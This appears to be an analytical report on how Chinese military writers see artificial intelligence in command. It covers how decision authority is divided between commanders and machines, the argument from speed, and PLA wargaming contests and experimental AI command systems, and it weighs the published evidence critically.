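# Human–machine teaming and the human role in the Chinese military's AI-assisted command

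## Why the PLA wants AI in command, and how to read its writings

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands it. Since 2016, Chinese officers, military academics and defence engineers have published extensively on artificial intelligence (AI) in command, the work a commander and staff do to direct forces in war. They generally expect software to take over part of that work, but they disagree about how much and about which decisions a person must keep.

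### Command work and where software can enter it

When a brigade receives an order to take a bridge by dawn, its intelligence officers assess who holds the bridge, how strong they are, and what could reinforce them. Operations officers plan, usually by drafting several courses of action and estimating the time, fuel and losses each would involve. The commander decides among them, and the staff turns the decision into orders for each battalion. If a battalion stalls in a minefield, the commander adjusts and the cycle starts again. Military writers in China, as elsewhere, often summarize this cycle as the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), and much of their writing on AI is about completing the loop faster than the enemy.

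Software can help at every step. It can merge drone video, radar tracks and radio intercepts into one picture, generate plans and test them in simulation, draft orders, and flag when events depart from the plan. So long as a person makes the choice, this is decision support. Decision authority is the right to make a choice binding on forces. A program that ranks three plans for taking the bridge has no such authority, but it gains some if the brigade's rules let it send the top-ranked plan straight to the battalions. In practice the distinction can be unclear, since a commander with ninety seconds and one recommendation on the screen may approve it without weighing it.

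With a human *in the loop*, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody takes part once the system is running. For an air-defence battery, an officer could authorise each shot, watch the battery fire and be able to stop it, or switch it on and leave. In *Command Confrontation*, a study of Chinese command systems for a Dutch think tank, Kania (2025) found the PLA's discussion of these options relatively pragmatic. PLA writers looked for whatever arrangement would work best in battle and were less inclined than American and NATO writers to treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement, though PLA leaders have tended to stress the human element too.

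How much a machine might decide also depends on the level of war. The tactical level covers decisions in single engagements, such as which target to attack and whether to fire. At the campaign level, which Western armies call operational, commanders plan, assign tasks and allocate resources to link operations across a theatre. The strategic level concerns the war as a whole, including when to start and stop fighting and whether to use weapons that cause mass casualties. Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, takes these examples from a 2019 article by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute.

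### From mechanization to intelligentization

The PLA describes its modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives the force large numbers of modern tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them with information technology that collects and shares data from weapons and sensors. Intelligentization (智能化) builds AI into weapons, command and training. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), explains that the third stage follows from the second because a force with enough networked weapons produces more information than people can manage, and needs AI to sort it and speed up decisions.

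The PLA has been working to computerize command since the 1970s. In 1973 Premier Zhou Enlai set up a pilot scheme for "command automation" in the Second Artillery, then China's missile force, and in 1978 the Central Military Commission decided to extend it to the other services. According to Kania, the early systems worked but were incompatible, and the services could share little information through them. In the 2000s the PLA responded with common standards and an integrated command platform. But informatization then left the PLA struggling to process and use its data, according to *Battlefield Singularity*, an earlier study of Chinese military AI (Kania, 2017).

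Chinese writers disagree about how much AI will change warfare. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University compare it with gunpowder and the steam engine, which they say each produced a new form of war. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position and argues that AI, as an information technology, belongs to the existing stage but could still transform war, depending on how far it develops. Iida, who collected these positions, thinks Li Dapeng's is the one on which most of the others could agree. The disagreement matters for command because anyone who expects a revolution, not just an upgrade, has to ask what the commander's job will become.

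The PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately keeps its definitions vague, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### AlphaGo and the official guidance

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. In response, the PLA held high-level seminars on the match and what it meant for command. Kania observed that the PLA had usually drawn lessons from foreign wars, but this time a game had shaped its thinking. One Chinese commentary likened the Go board to a battlefield.

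PLA strategists thought AlphaGo's match showed that a program could do the kind of complex analysis and planning that war demands. AlphaGo had also played moves that no human player had devised. The National Interest's *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race* says that a similar program applied to military decisions might find ways of fighting that no general had imagined. Speed was another consideration. According to Lawfare, some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human intelligence to keep up.

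The analogy has weaknesses. Unlike a Go player, a commander sees only part of the battlefield and faces an enemy who lies. Go's rules also never change, and a program can play itself millions of times to learn which moves win, but a commander cannot rerun a war. Kania reports that PLA specialists in command and wargaming recognised that a real battlefield is much more complex and uncertain than Go, even as PLA institutions began building their own wargaming programs.

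Official interest followed within months. On 20 April 2016 Xi inspected the Central Military Commission's joint battle command centre and, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses joint battle command for military reform* (2016), told officers there to change their ideas and innovate. In August the commission's Joint Staff Department published an article in the party journal *Seeking Truth*, presented as a study of Xi's remarks at the centre. It urged the PLA to develop intelligentized command decision-making using AI, big data and cloud computing. The department is near the top of the command system, so its article carries more weight than an academic's essay on AlphaGo.

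In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, a mostly civilian national programme. The plan lists a few military purposes, including support for command decision-making and "military deduction", which covers simulation and wargaming. Three months later Xi delivered his report to the 19th Party Congress. Its Chinese text uses the word for intelligentization, but the official English version reads "speed up development of intelligent military", so a search of the translation for "intelligentization" will not find the passage.

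The 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". Xi went further in his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022. He called for the combined development of mechanization, informatization and "smart technologies" (another translation of intelligentization), told the military to study the laws of informatized and intelligent warfare, and asked for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation*, published in The Strategist the week of the congress, treats this language as much more specific than the white paper's, but the added detail concerns unmanned forces. Xi also asked for a better joint command system, but did not mention AI in that passage. Neither congress report mentions machines making command decisions, and the 2017 plan refers only to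 supporting such decisions. The leadership has endorsed AI in command without saying in public how much authority it should have.

### The "five incapables"

The PLA is drawn to machine help partly because of the failings it sees in its own officers. In 2015 military leaders, including Xi, began to complain of the "five incapables" (五个不会), meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand the intentions of higher authorities, make operational decisions, deploy troops, or deal with the unexpected. These tasks cover nearly the whole cycle of command work, from assessment to adjustment. The formula doesn't specify how many commanders "some" refers to, and nobody outside the PLA can tell how common the failings are.

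The PLA's lack of combat experience makes its command weaknesses harder to fix. It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and border clashes with Vietnam died down by the end of the 1980s, so few serving officers have commanded troops under fire. The PLA has to rely on exercises and wargames instead. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*, an analysis of PLA wargaming, describes command decision-making as a current weakness that more wargaming could help correct.

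Software that assesses a situation and proposes plans looks like a remedy for several of the five failings. It could also speed up decisions. Dong Jianmin argued in *China National Defense Daily* that the human brain cannot absorb large volumes of fast-changing battlefield data, so decisions that rest on the commander alone will come too late. Rivalry with the United States adds pressure, because the PLA fell behind in the previous wave of military information technology and fears another "generational gap". Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, presented AI as a chance to overtake.

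There is limited evidence that the PLA wants AI because its commanders are weak, although the explanation is plausible. Wang and colleagues list the use of AI to offset officers' shortcomings as a possibility to watch for. The PLA first responded to the "five incapables" with more training, through harder exercises against dedicated opposing forces and a reformed curriculum at the National Defense University. PLA commentaries still describe the problem as not "fully resolved", though Kania warns against dismissing a decade of progress.

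There are also reasons to doubt the remedy. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that officers who use AI must ask it suitable questions and understand its limits. An officer who cannot judge a situation may be no better at judging a machine's assessment of it. PLA researchers also complain that they have too little real-world data to train military AI, and the PLA has little combat data of its own because it has not fought for decades. The researchers propose collecting more data from varied operational scenarios and filling the gaps with synthetic data, but synthetic data reproduces any wrong assumptions its makers hold about war.

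### How to read the evidence

Outsiders know this debate almost entirely through open publications, and different kinds of publication are evidence of different things. Congress reports and white papers show what the leadership has endorsed, but only in very general terms. *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's official newspaper, carries more detail. Wang and colleagues found that between January 2024 and July 2025 it ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The contributors ranged from an air-defence brigade to the Academy of Military Science. The newspaper's editors answer to the military leadership, so an article's publication shows that they were willing to print its argument. Publication does not make the argument policy, because the newspaper also ran several of the articles in which writers disagree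 about the nature of intelligentized warfare.

Academic journals are more technical and often franker, but they mostly publish proposals. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, defence-industry researchers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12; most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. Authors outside the military may know little about secret programmes, and those inside may lack clearance to know of them or permission to write about them. But both groups write for fellow Chinese specialists, so they have little reason to mislead foreigners.

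Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so writers approach sensitive subjects indirectly. Some recommend that China develop a technology without mentioning that it lacks it, and Bresnick counted such recommendations as signs of a perceived weakness. Some describe a difficulty as common to all militaries. Others summarise what foreign scholars fear about autonomous weapons or machine error and leave readers to draw the parallel with the PLA. Such a summary shows that the subject interests the author and that an editor was willing to print it. Readers usually need other evidence from the article to tell whether the author shares the fear.

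The absence of a topic from these writings is even harder to interpret. Bresnick found many authors worried that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 journals and newspapers in 2024 and 2025, found little attention to escalation. Opinion may have shifted, or censorship may have tightened. But the two studies also searched different publications with different questions, which alone could explain much of the difference in their findings.

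None of this material shows what the PLA has in service. Wang and colleagues caution that journal research may not represent operational practice, and they use news reports of actual use as a partial check. Trade shows are also a poor guide because their displays are advertising. In 2018, for example, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation displayed a mission system that could reportedly learn independently and sum up combat experience. The public record can also understate what exists. Kania considers it almost certain that development and experimentation go well beyond what firms and the military choose to reveal. Better evidence of fielding comes from purchase contracts and from reports of exercises that identify both the system and the unit using it.

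## Human–machine integration and the division of decision authority

According to Iida, most PLA writers on command expect people and machines to make decisions together, each covering for the other's weaknesses. Human–machine integration (人机融合) means combining human judgement and machine computation in one decision process. It is easily confused with decision support, crewed and uncrewed platforms fighting together, and full autonomy.

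### What integration means

Suppose a brigade has to capture a bridge by dawn. With decision support, software ranks three plans and the commander picks one. With integration, the commander might sketch a plan, learn from the software that the northern battalion will run short of fuel, shift the attack south, and ask for a new estimate. It would then be hard to tell which parts of the plan came from the commander and which from the software. Integration describes how they work together, but it doesn't determine who has the authority to decide. The brigade's rules may require the commander's signature on the finished plan, or they may let the software issue parts of it.

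Crewed–uncrewed cooperation concerns weapons. An article in *PLA Daily* (2023) defines its goal as coordinating different crewed and uncrewed platforms in one formation. A tank company that advances on a bridge with robot vehicles fits this description even if its commander planned the attack on paper. The article rates the autonomy of uncrewed platforms as still low and calls for them to hold formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from the crewed platform without constant steering.

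Full autonomy takes people out of the loop, but the machine's task can still be narrow or broad. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu, writing in *PLA Daily* (2021), distinguish weapons that follow set rules, weapons that adapt to a commander's intent, and weapons that adjust an operation to fit an overall concept. Weapons of the third kind would do some of a commander's work.

In a January 2020 *PLA Daily* article, Xu Chunlei and colleagues expected AI to enter every stage of command. According to Iida's summary, they saw today's command systems as external tools of the human brain, because these systems only collect, process and pass on information. Future systems would extend the brain and merge with it into a "command brain" (指挥大脑), and joint decisions by human and machine would become the main method of command. This concept doesn't settle what happens when human and machine disagree.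 Xu and colleagues weren't trying to do away with commanders, however. A week earlier, Xu and co-author Yang Wenzhe had helped write a companion article on what AI would leave unchanged in war, which Iida lists among those that stress the human role.

Li Minghai of the National Defense University went further in 2019, describing three kinds of "intelligentized decision". In human–machine decisions, people make the high-level choices that call for creativity, and machines do the heavy calculation. "Cloud brain" decisions depend on a network that links scattered units, gathers their information and acts as the centre of command and control. After a cyberattack, the network would quickly reconfigure itself to keep working. "Neural network" decisions would follow if the technology advances far enough, and would involve no people, even in matters of strategy.

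Li Minghai's categories overlap. The cloud brain is a way of arranging computers that can work with or without a general at its centre. Decision-support software can also use neural networks, so only the absence of people sets "neural network" decisions apart, and it makes them a form of full autonomy. They need not involve a conscious machine. The English version of Iida's study mentions AI that can "deepen self-awareness", but the Japanese original (2020) refers only to AI deepening, or developing, itself.

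Li Zhe, Wang Ke and colleagues (2025) divide decision authority by type of task in *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a review in a Chinese electronics journal with some defence funding. They recommend human-led decisions where uncertainty is high and the problem is open-ended, machine-led decisions where uncertainty is lower, and collaborative decisions, in which human and machine work as equals, where their strengths complement each other. In the Chinese text, they give resource allocation and production scheduling as typical machine-led work, with people stepping in only when the situation becomes complex. They assign strategic decisions to people, with machines assisting.

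The Chinese text also defines a human "on the loop" as someone who has equal decision rights with the machine, watches it and can intervene. This is odd because a person who can override a machine has more authority than it does, and two equals would need a rule for breaking ties. The military systems the review cites as examples are all American, among them the Aegis naval combat system and Palantir's Gotham software, so the review does not show what the PLA operates.

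The terminology remains unsettled. In 2020 Iida found PLA writers using "joint decision-making" (共同决策), "mixed decisions" (混合决定) and "joint decisions" (共同决定), and expected one term to prevail once they agreed on what they wanted. In the 2022 *PLA Daily* article *Accelerating the Integration of Artificial Intelligence into Modern Command Decision-Making*, Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Jian preferred "collaborative decision-making" (协同决策). Li Zhe and colleagues call the whole field "fusion", keep "collaborative" for one of its three types, and say the field still lacks a unified theory. The word "autonomous" can also mislead, because Zhou and colleagues apply it to software that generates plans and selects the best, even though they say people should lead and machines should assist.

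### The argument from speed

The main argument for giving machines decision authority, as well as tasks, is that people are too slow. It has four premises: combat moves faster than people can react, the slower side loses, machine decisions are good enough to rely on, and human approval takes more time than a force can spare. If all four are true, a commander who insists on approving every action will lose to one who lets machines take some actions without approval.

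To support the claim about pace, Li Shihua and colleagues write in *PLA Daily* that the cycle from observation to action took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. They add that drones found and struck targets in almost real time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. They conclude that decisions based only on a commander's experience have become dull and slow.

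They give no source for the figures, which probably don't all measure the same thing. An armed drone carries its own camera and missile, so the figure for 2020 is the time needed to hit one target. Three days sounds more like the time needed to plan, approve and fly an air strike. People made the decisions throughout the period, even as the time fell from three days to ten minutes. Better sensors, faster communications and the arming of drones could explain much of the change. The figures show that forces can strike faster than they used to, but not that human judgement is now what slows them down. Human reaction time matters much more when a missile is seconds away than when a staff is planning a landing for next week.

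Zhou and colleagues want the PLA to complete each decision cycle faster and run more cycles in parallel to seize the initiative. This makes sense when a target will soon move or an opening will close. But Li Shihua and colleagues expect enemies to respond to intelligentized forces with data decoys and attacks on algorithms, and an enemy who can plant false data benefits if the PLA acts on it immediately.

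The premise that machine decisions are good enough has the least support. PLA writers cite wargaming contests as evidence, and some have also cited exams. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) surveys *PLA Daily* articles from 2023 and reports the argument that AI might well surpass most commanders because it had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the US bar exam and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad. Unlike a battlefield, however, an exam provides the information a candidate needs, and no enemy has tampered with that information.

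Machine learning generally needs large amounts of labelled data, meaning examples that someone has marked with the right answer. According to Takagi, *PLA Daily* contributors note that reconnaissance and intercepted communications produce unlabelled data. A drone, for example, returns thousands of images of a wood with no labels to show which shadows are tanks. Camouflage and deception add false data, and the confusion of battle adds anomalies and corrupted records. A model that learns from such material may find patterns that the enemy put there. For this reason, some contributors doubt that methods that succeeded in speech recognition or self-driving cars will work in war. The PLA is also short of real combat data.

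Li Shihua and colleagues also expect commanders to face incomplete intelligence, uncertain boundaries of confrontation and unclear rules of engagement. Zhou and colleagues expect decisions based on complete data to replace those based on intuition, but they undermine this case by warning of "garbage in, garbage out" and of corrupted data that nobody can detect because the model's workings are opaque. They propose identifying false and poor-quality data before it enters the system. But software that detects deception also has to learn from examples, and an enemy will not reveal its best methods before a war.

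These objections don't prove that machines would decide worse than people. Commanders read the same false reports, and a sound decision is useless if it comes too late. Whether a machine or a person decides better depends on the task. A missile-defence system works from radar measurements and the physics of flight. Its builders can test it against real targets, although Li Shihua and colleagues expect future ballistic missiles to mix real warheads with decoys and vary their paths. A campaign staff has to judge what the enemy commander intends, and there are hardly any labelled examples for that.

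Human approval also takes less time than the argument implies. An officer can give it in advance by specifying the airspace in which a battery may fire and the kinds of target it may engage, so the battery does not have to wait. In slower work the delay hardly matters. If a staff spends six hours on a plan, the ten minutes the commander takes to read it add little.

The argument is therefore strongest for fast tasks with good measurements, such as stopping missiles, and weakens as decisions become slower and depend more on guessing the enemy's intentions. Most PLA writers seem to agree. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, examined 52 articles for CNA, an American research organisation. Most of the writers would keep people in command at the strategic level and give them limited control at the tactical level. A minority expected machines to replace people completely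 because of speed.

### The three-level scheme

Researchers at the Academy of Military Science set out such a division in *PLA Daily* in April 2019. The lead author's name is probably Yuan Yi, and the co-authors are Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun. The English version of Iida's study calls the lead author Yuan Yun, but the Japanese original uses Japanese forms of Chinese characters, and the character it prints, 芸, is the Japanese form of 艺, pronounced *yi*. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite a Yuan Yi who wrote on intelligentization in 2019.

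The article's title puts "autonomous decision-making" in quotation marks and begins with "also on" (也谈), a phrase Chinese authors often use to join or answer an existing discussion. The article looks like a reply, though Iida doesn't identify an earlier article.

| Level | Decisions the authors name | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Choosing targets and permitting attacks, as in air defence, missile defence and network defence | Machines, except where a case is politically sensitive, has a special purpose or arises in a complex environment |
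| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets, allocating resources | People, with part of the authority passing to machines |
| Strategic | Personnel, when to start and end a war, control of weapons that cause mass casualties | People, with AI in a supporting role |

Yuan and colleagues justify the tactical rule on grounds of speed. They say that machines react so much faster than humans that the transfer of authority is already accelerating, and that slow human control would cause avoidable failures. At the campaign level, they expect AI to save labour as well as time.

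Suppose a ballistic missile is a few minutes from an airbase. Under the scheme, the defence system tracks it, separates warheads from decoys, assigns interceptors and fires. Officers have already decided matters such as which bases to protect first and when to switch the system to automatic. But if the two countries are in a crisis and not yet at war, the case falls under the scheme's exception for politically sensitive situations, and a person should command directly, however fast the missile is.

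The campaign rule is vaguer because, in Iida's account, it doesn't specify which part of the decision goes to the machine. For a theatre commander with six brigades and two possible landing sites, a partial transfer could let software assign ships, fuel and escorts while the commander chooses the site. It could also let software move whole brigades, provided it keeps one in reserve. The choice matters because a small decision can determine a larger one. If the software has already sent most of the fuel to the northern port, the commander is no longer free to land in the south.

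The division of authority is simpler when the decision is whether to end a war. Software could estimate how long the ammunition will last or what another month of fighting would cost, and political leaders would decide. Nobody has to agree to a ceasefire within seconds, so speed is no reason to give the machine a larger role. Yuan and colleagues add that people should keep the final decision on strategy even if AI improves dramatically, so their objection to machine authority can't rest only on the weakness of present software.

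The scheme is hardest to apply to a tactical shot that has strategic consequences. Suppose a warship near a disputed reef detects an unidentified aircraft closing fast. Whether to fire is a tactical decision, but if the aircraft is a foreign patrol plane, firing could start a war, and the scheme reserves that choice for people. Its exception for politically sensitive cases should cover this one, but either a person or the software has to recognise that the case is sensitive. The commander can do so beforehand by keeping the ship's weapons under human control for the whole crisis and accepting a slower defence against a real attack. If the software has to recognise it, the machine makes the political judgement that the exception reserves for people.

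Li Zhe and colleagues' test handles this case better in one respect, because under it a person should lead when the aircraft's identity is uncertain, as it is here, even if nobody has foreseen the political consequences. Zhou and colleagues would also divide work by level of command, but they add the type of task as a criterion and want people to step in with their own judgement at critical moments. Neither approach gives the officer on the warship more time to weigh what the software recommends.

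The three-level scheme would also take authority mainly from junior officers. According to Kania, the PLA centralises command at the strategic level but recognises the importance of commanders' initiative on a complex and uncertain battlefield. Front-line officers exercise that initiative largely through tactical decisions. The scheme would give many of these decisions to machines and leave the powers of generals and party leaders almost intact.

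### A forecast in three phases

Yuan and colleagues set a fixed limit on machine authority, at least for strategy, but other PLA writers expect the limit to move as the technology improves. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 referred to military uses of AI, and 40 discussed its use in decision-making. Some of the writers forecast development in three phases.

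In phase one, AI improves the quality of human decisions. For example, a commander analysing a mission asks a large language model trained on accounts of ancient wars for similar cases. In phase two, AI takes part in the whole planning process, with the commander supplying guidance and the model writing the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or even the entire operational plan. In phase three, AI takes part from planning through combat and dominates battlefield decisions. Takagi reports that writers thought AI would probably reach this phase.

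Their optimism comes partly from AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against itself without studying human games and then beat its predecessor. The writers infer that AI could likewise learn to predict future wars without learning from past ones. The inference has the same weakness as the analogy with AlphaGo, since a program that practises war against itself depends on the accuracy of somebody's simulation. Other contributors warned that a model might have to learn within minutes or even seconds to keep up with a battle, and some thought that only quantum computers could do the necessary calculations.

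*PLA Daily* published differing views that same year. Some writers saw current AI only as an aid to drafting, simulating and improving plans, and others expected people to remain in charge of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Takagi doesn't count how many writers supported the three-phase forecast, so his survey shows that the idea was circulating but not that most of them held it.

The forecast and the 2019 scheme conflict only at the campaign level. Both allow machines to take over many tactical decisions, and because phase three concerns the battlefield, leaders could still decide when to end the war. Yuan and colleagues would transfer only part of the authority over campaigns, whereas an AI that dominates everything from planning to combat would leave the campaign commander little to decide.

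Language models make the middle phase easier to imagine, because a commander can give them guidance in ordinary sentences. *PLA Daily* writers also listed the models' faults. A model picks each word according to probabilities learned in training, so its answers on military subjects missing from its training data may be little better than random. They added that an enemy could contaminate the data and that the model could not update itself in real time. The last criticism is now dated, since newer systems can look up fresh information. Contamination remains a problem because fresh battlefield reports may be false. Li Zhe and colleagues still listed hallucination, the confident production of false statements, as a limitation of AI in 2025.

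These uses leave people with different degrees of authority. A commander who asks a model about past wars keeps all of it. A commander who receives a complete fire plan from the model can still reject it, but checking the plan properly may take nearly as long as writing one. The model becomes a full command agent when it can send orders to units and revise them as the battle changes. In the forecast, this happens only in phase three, and Takagi's summary does not specify whether a person could still stop it.

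## AI wargaming contests and experimental command systems

PLA writers who trust machine decisions point to wargames in which programs have beaten people. Chinese organisers call these contests human–machine confrontation (人机对抗). How much a win proves depends on the game, the opponents and the number of games played.

### How a program plays a wargame

A computer wargame consists of a map, a scenario, pieces that stand for units, and rules for movement, sight and combat. Two sides, red and blue, give orders to their pieces, and the computer works out the results. In a game about capturing a bridge, for example, red sees only the blue units that its own pieces can observe. When red orders a tank platoon to fire, the computer rolls virtual dice, and the shot may destroy the target, suppress it or have no effect.

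Go is a much simpler contest than a wargame. Its players see the whole board and start with equal forces, chance plays no part, and a player makes about 150 decisions in a game. A wargame can require thousands, according to *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, a 2023 survey by Yin, Zhao and colleagues from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The sides in a wargame are also unequal. In some scenarios red has the weaker force but better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks. The video game StarCraft, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat top players, hides information like a wargame, but its designers balanced the sides and players can replace their losses. Wargame players cannot replace destroyed units, so one bad dice roll can decide the result.

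Developers build wargame-playing programs in two main ways. The first is to study strong human players and write their experience down as rules, such as "if enemy tanks are in range and your own are in cover, fire". These programs are fairly easy to build and explain, but limited by the skill of the people they copy. The second is reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a huge number of games, usually against versions of itself, and gradually favours the actions that earn the highest rewards. Some developers combine the two, using rules to position the units at the start and a learned policy for the fighting.

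When Yin and colleagues wrote their survey, most programs in Chinese competitions were rule-based. A win by such a program shows that its developers understood the game well, but not that a machine has discovered a new way to fight, the kind of discovery that impressed PLA strategists about AlphaGo.

### The contests of 2017 and 2018

Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University led the development of the PLA's large wargaming systems. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he then explored how AI could support decisions and improve wargames, for example by making the "blue force", the simulated enemy in PLA exercises, more capable. In a 2017 article, Hu and colleagues argued that the hardest part of wargaming was simulating intelligent human behaviour. They reduced the difficulty to two problems: understanding the battlefield situation and deciding correctly what to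 do next. These are also two of the things PLA leaders had said their own commanders could not do, in a criticism known as the "five incapables".

In September 2017 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, co-sponsored a forum on AI and wargaming at the university. Prophet 1.0 (先知1.0), a program from the Institute of Automation, beat human teams there seven games to one with no human help. In December it beat leading teams three to one. In April 2018 the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a state rocket developer, held a contest in which an "AI commander program" called Xiao Yi (小奕) beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two.

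These are small samples. If the program and the humans were equally strong, no game affected another and there were no draws, the program would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of winning at least seven games out of eight, a 14 per cent chance of winning at least six out of eight, and a 31 per cent chance of winning at least three out of four. Only the first of these results would be surprising. Even that one is compatible with a wide range of ability, since the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for Prophet's underlying win rate runs from about 47 per cent to over 99 per cent.

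The assumptions behind the calculation are also doubtful. Because the two sides in a wargame are unequal, a program that always commanded the stronger one could win 7–1 without playing better than its opponents. The reported scores don't show who commanded which side. The games may not have been independent, since a team that falls for a program's usual trick in one game may fall for it again in the next. Xiao Yi's opponents came from civilian institutions, so its score doesn't measure how it compares with PLA commanders.

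A larger contest, "Prophet • Battle Sage" (先知•兵圣), ran from September to December 2018. Universities, research institutes and technology companies entered programs that played against people and against one another. The organisers wanted an open test platform that would improve both the programs and the human players. The Jamestown Foundation notes that such contests also generate data for training later programs.

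### War Skull, AlphaWar and the virtual commander

The PLA's National University of Defense Technology built a series of wargaming programs called War Skull (战颅). Defense One (2025) reports that the second generation, from 2020, uses modular strategies to adapt to different opponents, but that its value in real combat remains uncertain. Kania lists War Skull among systems that have reportedly moved towards operational use. However, she cites a December 2020 article on the university's own website, whose title is about War Skull II winning on an "intelligent game field", so it is evidence of success in a game but only weak evidence that a military unit uses the system.

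AlphaWar, also from the Institute of Automation, learned from human play and by playing against itself. Yin and colleagues write that in 2020, in games against professional-level players, it passed the Turing test, a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human. Chen reports in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* (South China Morning Post, 2023) that experienced strategists played many rounds with or against AlphaWar without identifying it as a machine.

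The survey covers the claim in one sentence and doesn't state how many judges took part, how many games they saw or how often they guessed wrong. Passing wouldn't prove strong play, because a program that copied mediocre human players closely enough would also pass. Players and experts made a more useful, direct comparison after a test tournament, rating AlphaWar and the top-ranked human on weapons use, terrain, coordination of forces, strategy and speed of reaction. Chen reports that AlphaWar trailed the best human strategists in coordination and weapons use. Neither account documents any military use.

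The institute also runs MiaoSuan, an online platform for such games. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it held more than 400,000 recorded battles by 2025. Tens of thousands of people from over 7,000 organisations had played on it, along with more than 1,000 AI programs. A single contest of eight games is weak evidence of a program's strength, but a platform of this size could measure it well, at least within its own rules.

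Contests have continued. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Bresnick's study, lists 18 national technology challenges that Chinese media reported, mainly between 2023 and 2025. Two are wargaming contests: "Prophet – Sage of War", which appears to be the 2018 competition under another translation, and a joint-operations challenge meant to support research on next-generation planning systems. More than half of the 18 concern drones or defences against them. In November 2025 the CICC issued a standard, *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system*. This suggests that enough organisations now build these systems to need common rules, but it doesn't show that commanders use them in operations.

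In 2024 a team under Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, described a "virtual commander". It holds supreme command in large simulations that involve every branch of the PLA, a role that would otherwise need a senior officer. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that the team modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws. A faithful imitation would help planners simulate how a real general might react, but it would not command any better than the general. The program runs only in the laboratory, and people keep command of real forces.

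### A disputed report about Baidu's chatbot

Foreign readers often learn about this research from newspaper accounts of Chinese journal articles, and these accounts can be badly wrong. On 12 January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA laboratory had connected a military AI to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. The AI supposedly converted sensor data and front-line reports into text, passed it to the chatbots and wrote follow-up questions without human involvement. On the next trading day, Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong.

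The newsletter Pekingnology checked the South China Morning Post report against the researchers' article and concluded, in *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, that the military AI did not exist. The researchers, from a PLA university, had proposed a design for one and called it a preliminary idea. Their "experiments" consisted of three prompts they typed by hand, two to Ernie and one to Spark.

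One prompt listed American and Libyan forces and asked Ernie how the Americans would attack. The newspaper reported that the models had predicted the next American move, but the prompt already included the assumption that the Americans would first destroy Libya's air defences and then strike the main targets. The aircraft and targets it listed also match the American raid on Libya in 1986, which Ernie could have learned about from its training data.

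Pekingnology quotes the Chinese text at length and makes a convincing case that the newspaper's report was wrong about what PLA researchers had achieved. But it goes too far in concluding that there was no link with the PLA. PLA researchers tried out the chatbots and wanted to build such a system, so the newspaper was right about their interest.

### The 2026 battalion-level agent

On 12 March 2026, researchers led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology published a paper on a more advanced system in *Command Control and Simulation*, the journal that had carried the article about Ernie. The South China Morning Post reported on the paper, and other outlets repeated the story.

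The system combines large language models with battlefield data to help a battalion commander. It picks out the most important reports and identifies what the commander still doesn't know. The researchers tested it in a simulated amphibious landing and compared it with five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that it let the command team act 43 per cent faster "than before". Under electronic jamming, it recalled vital data with over 90 per cent accuracy, which the experts could not match.

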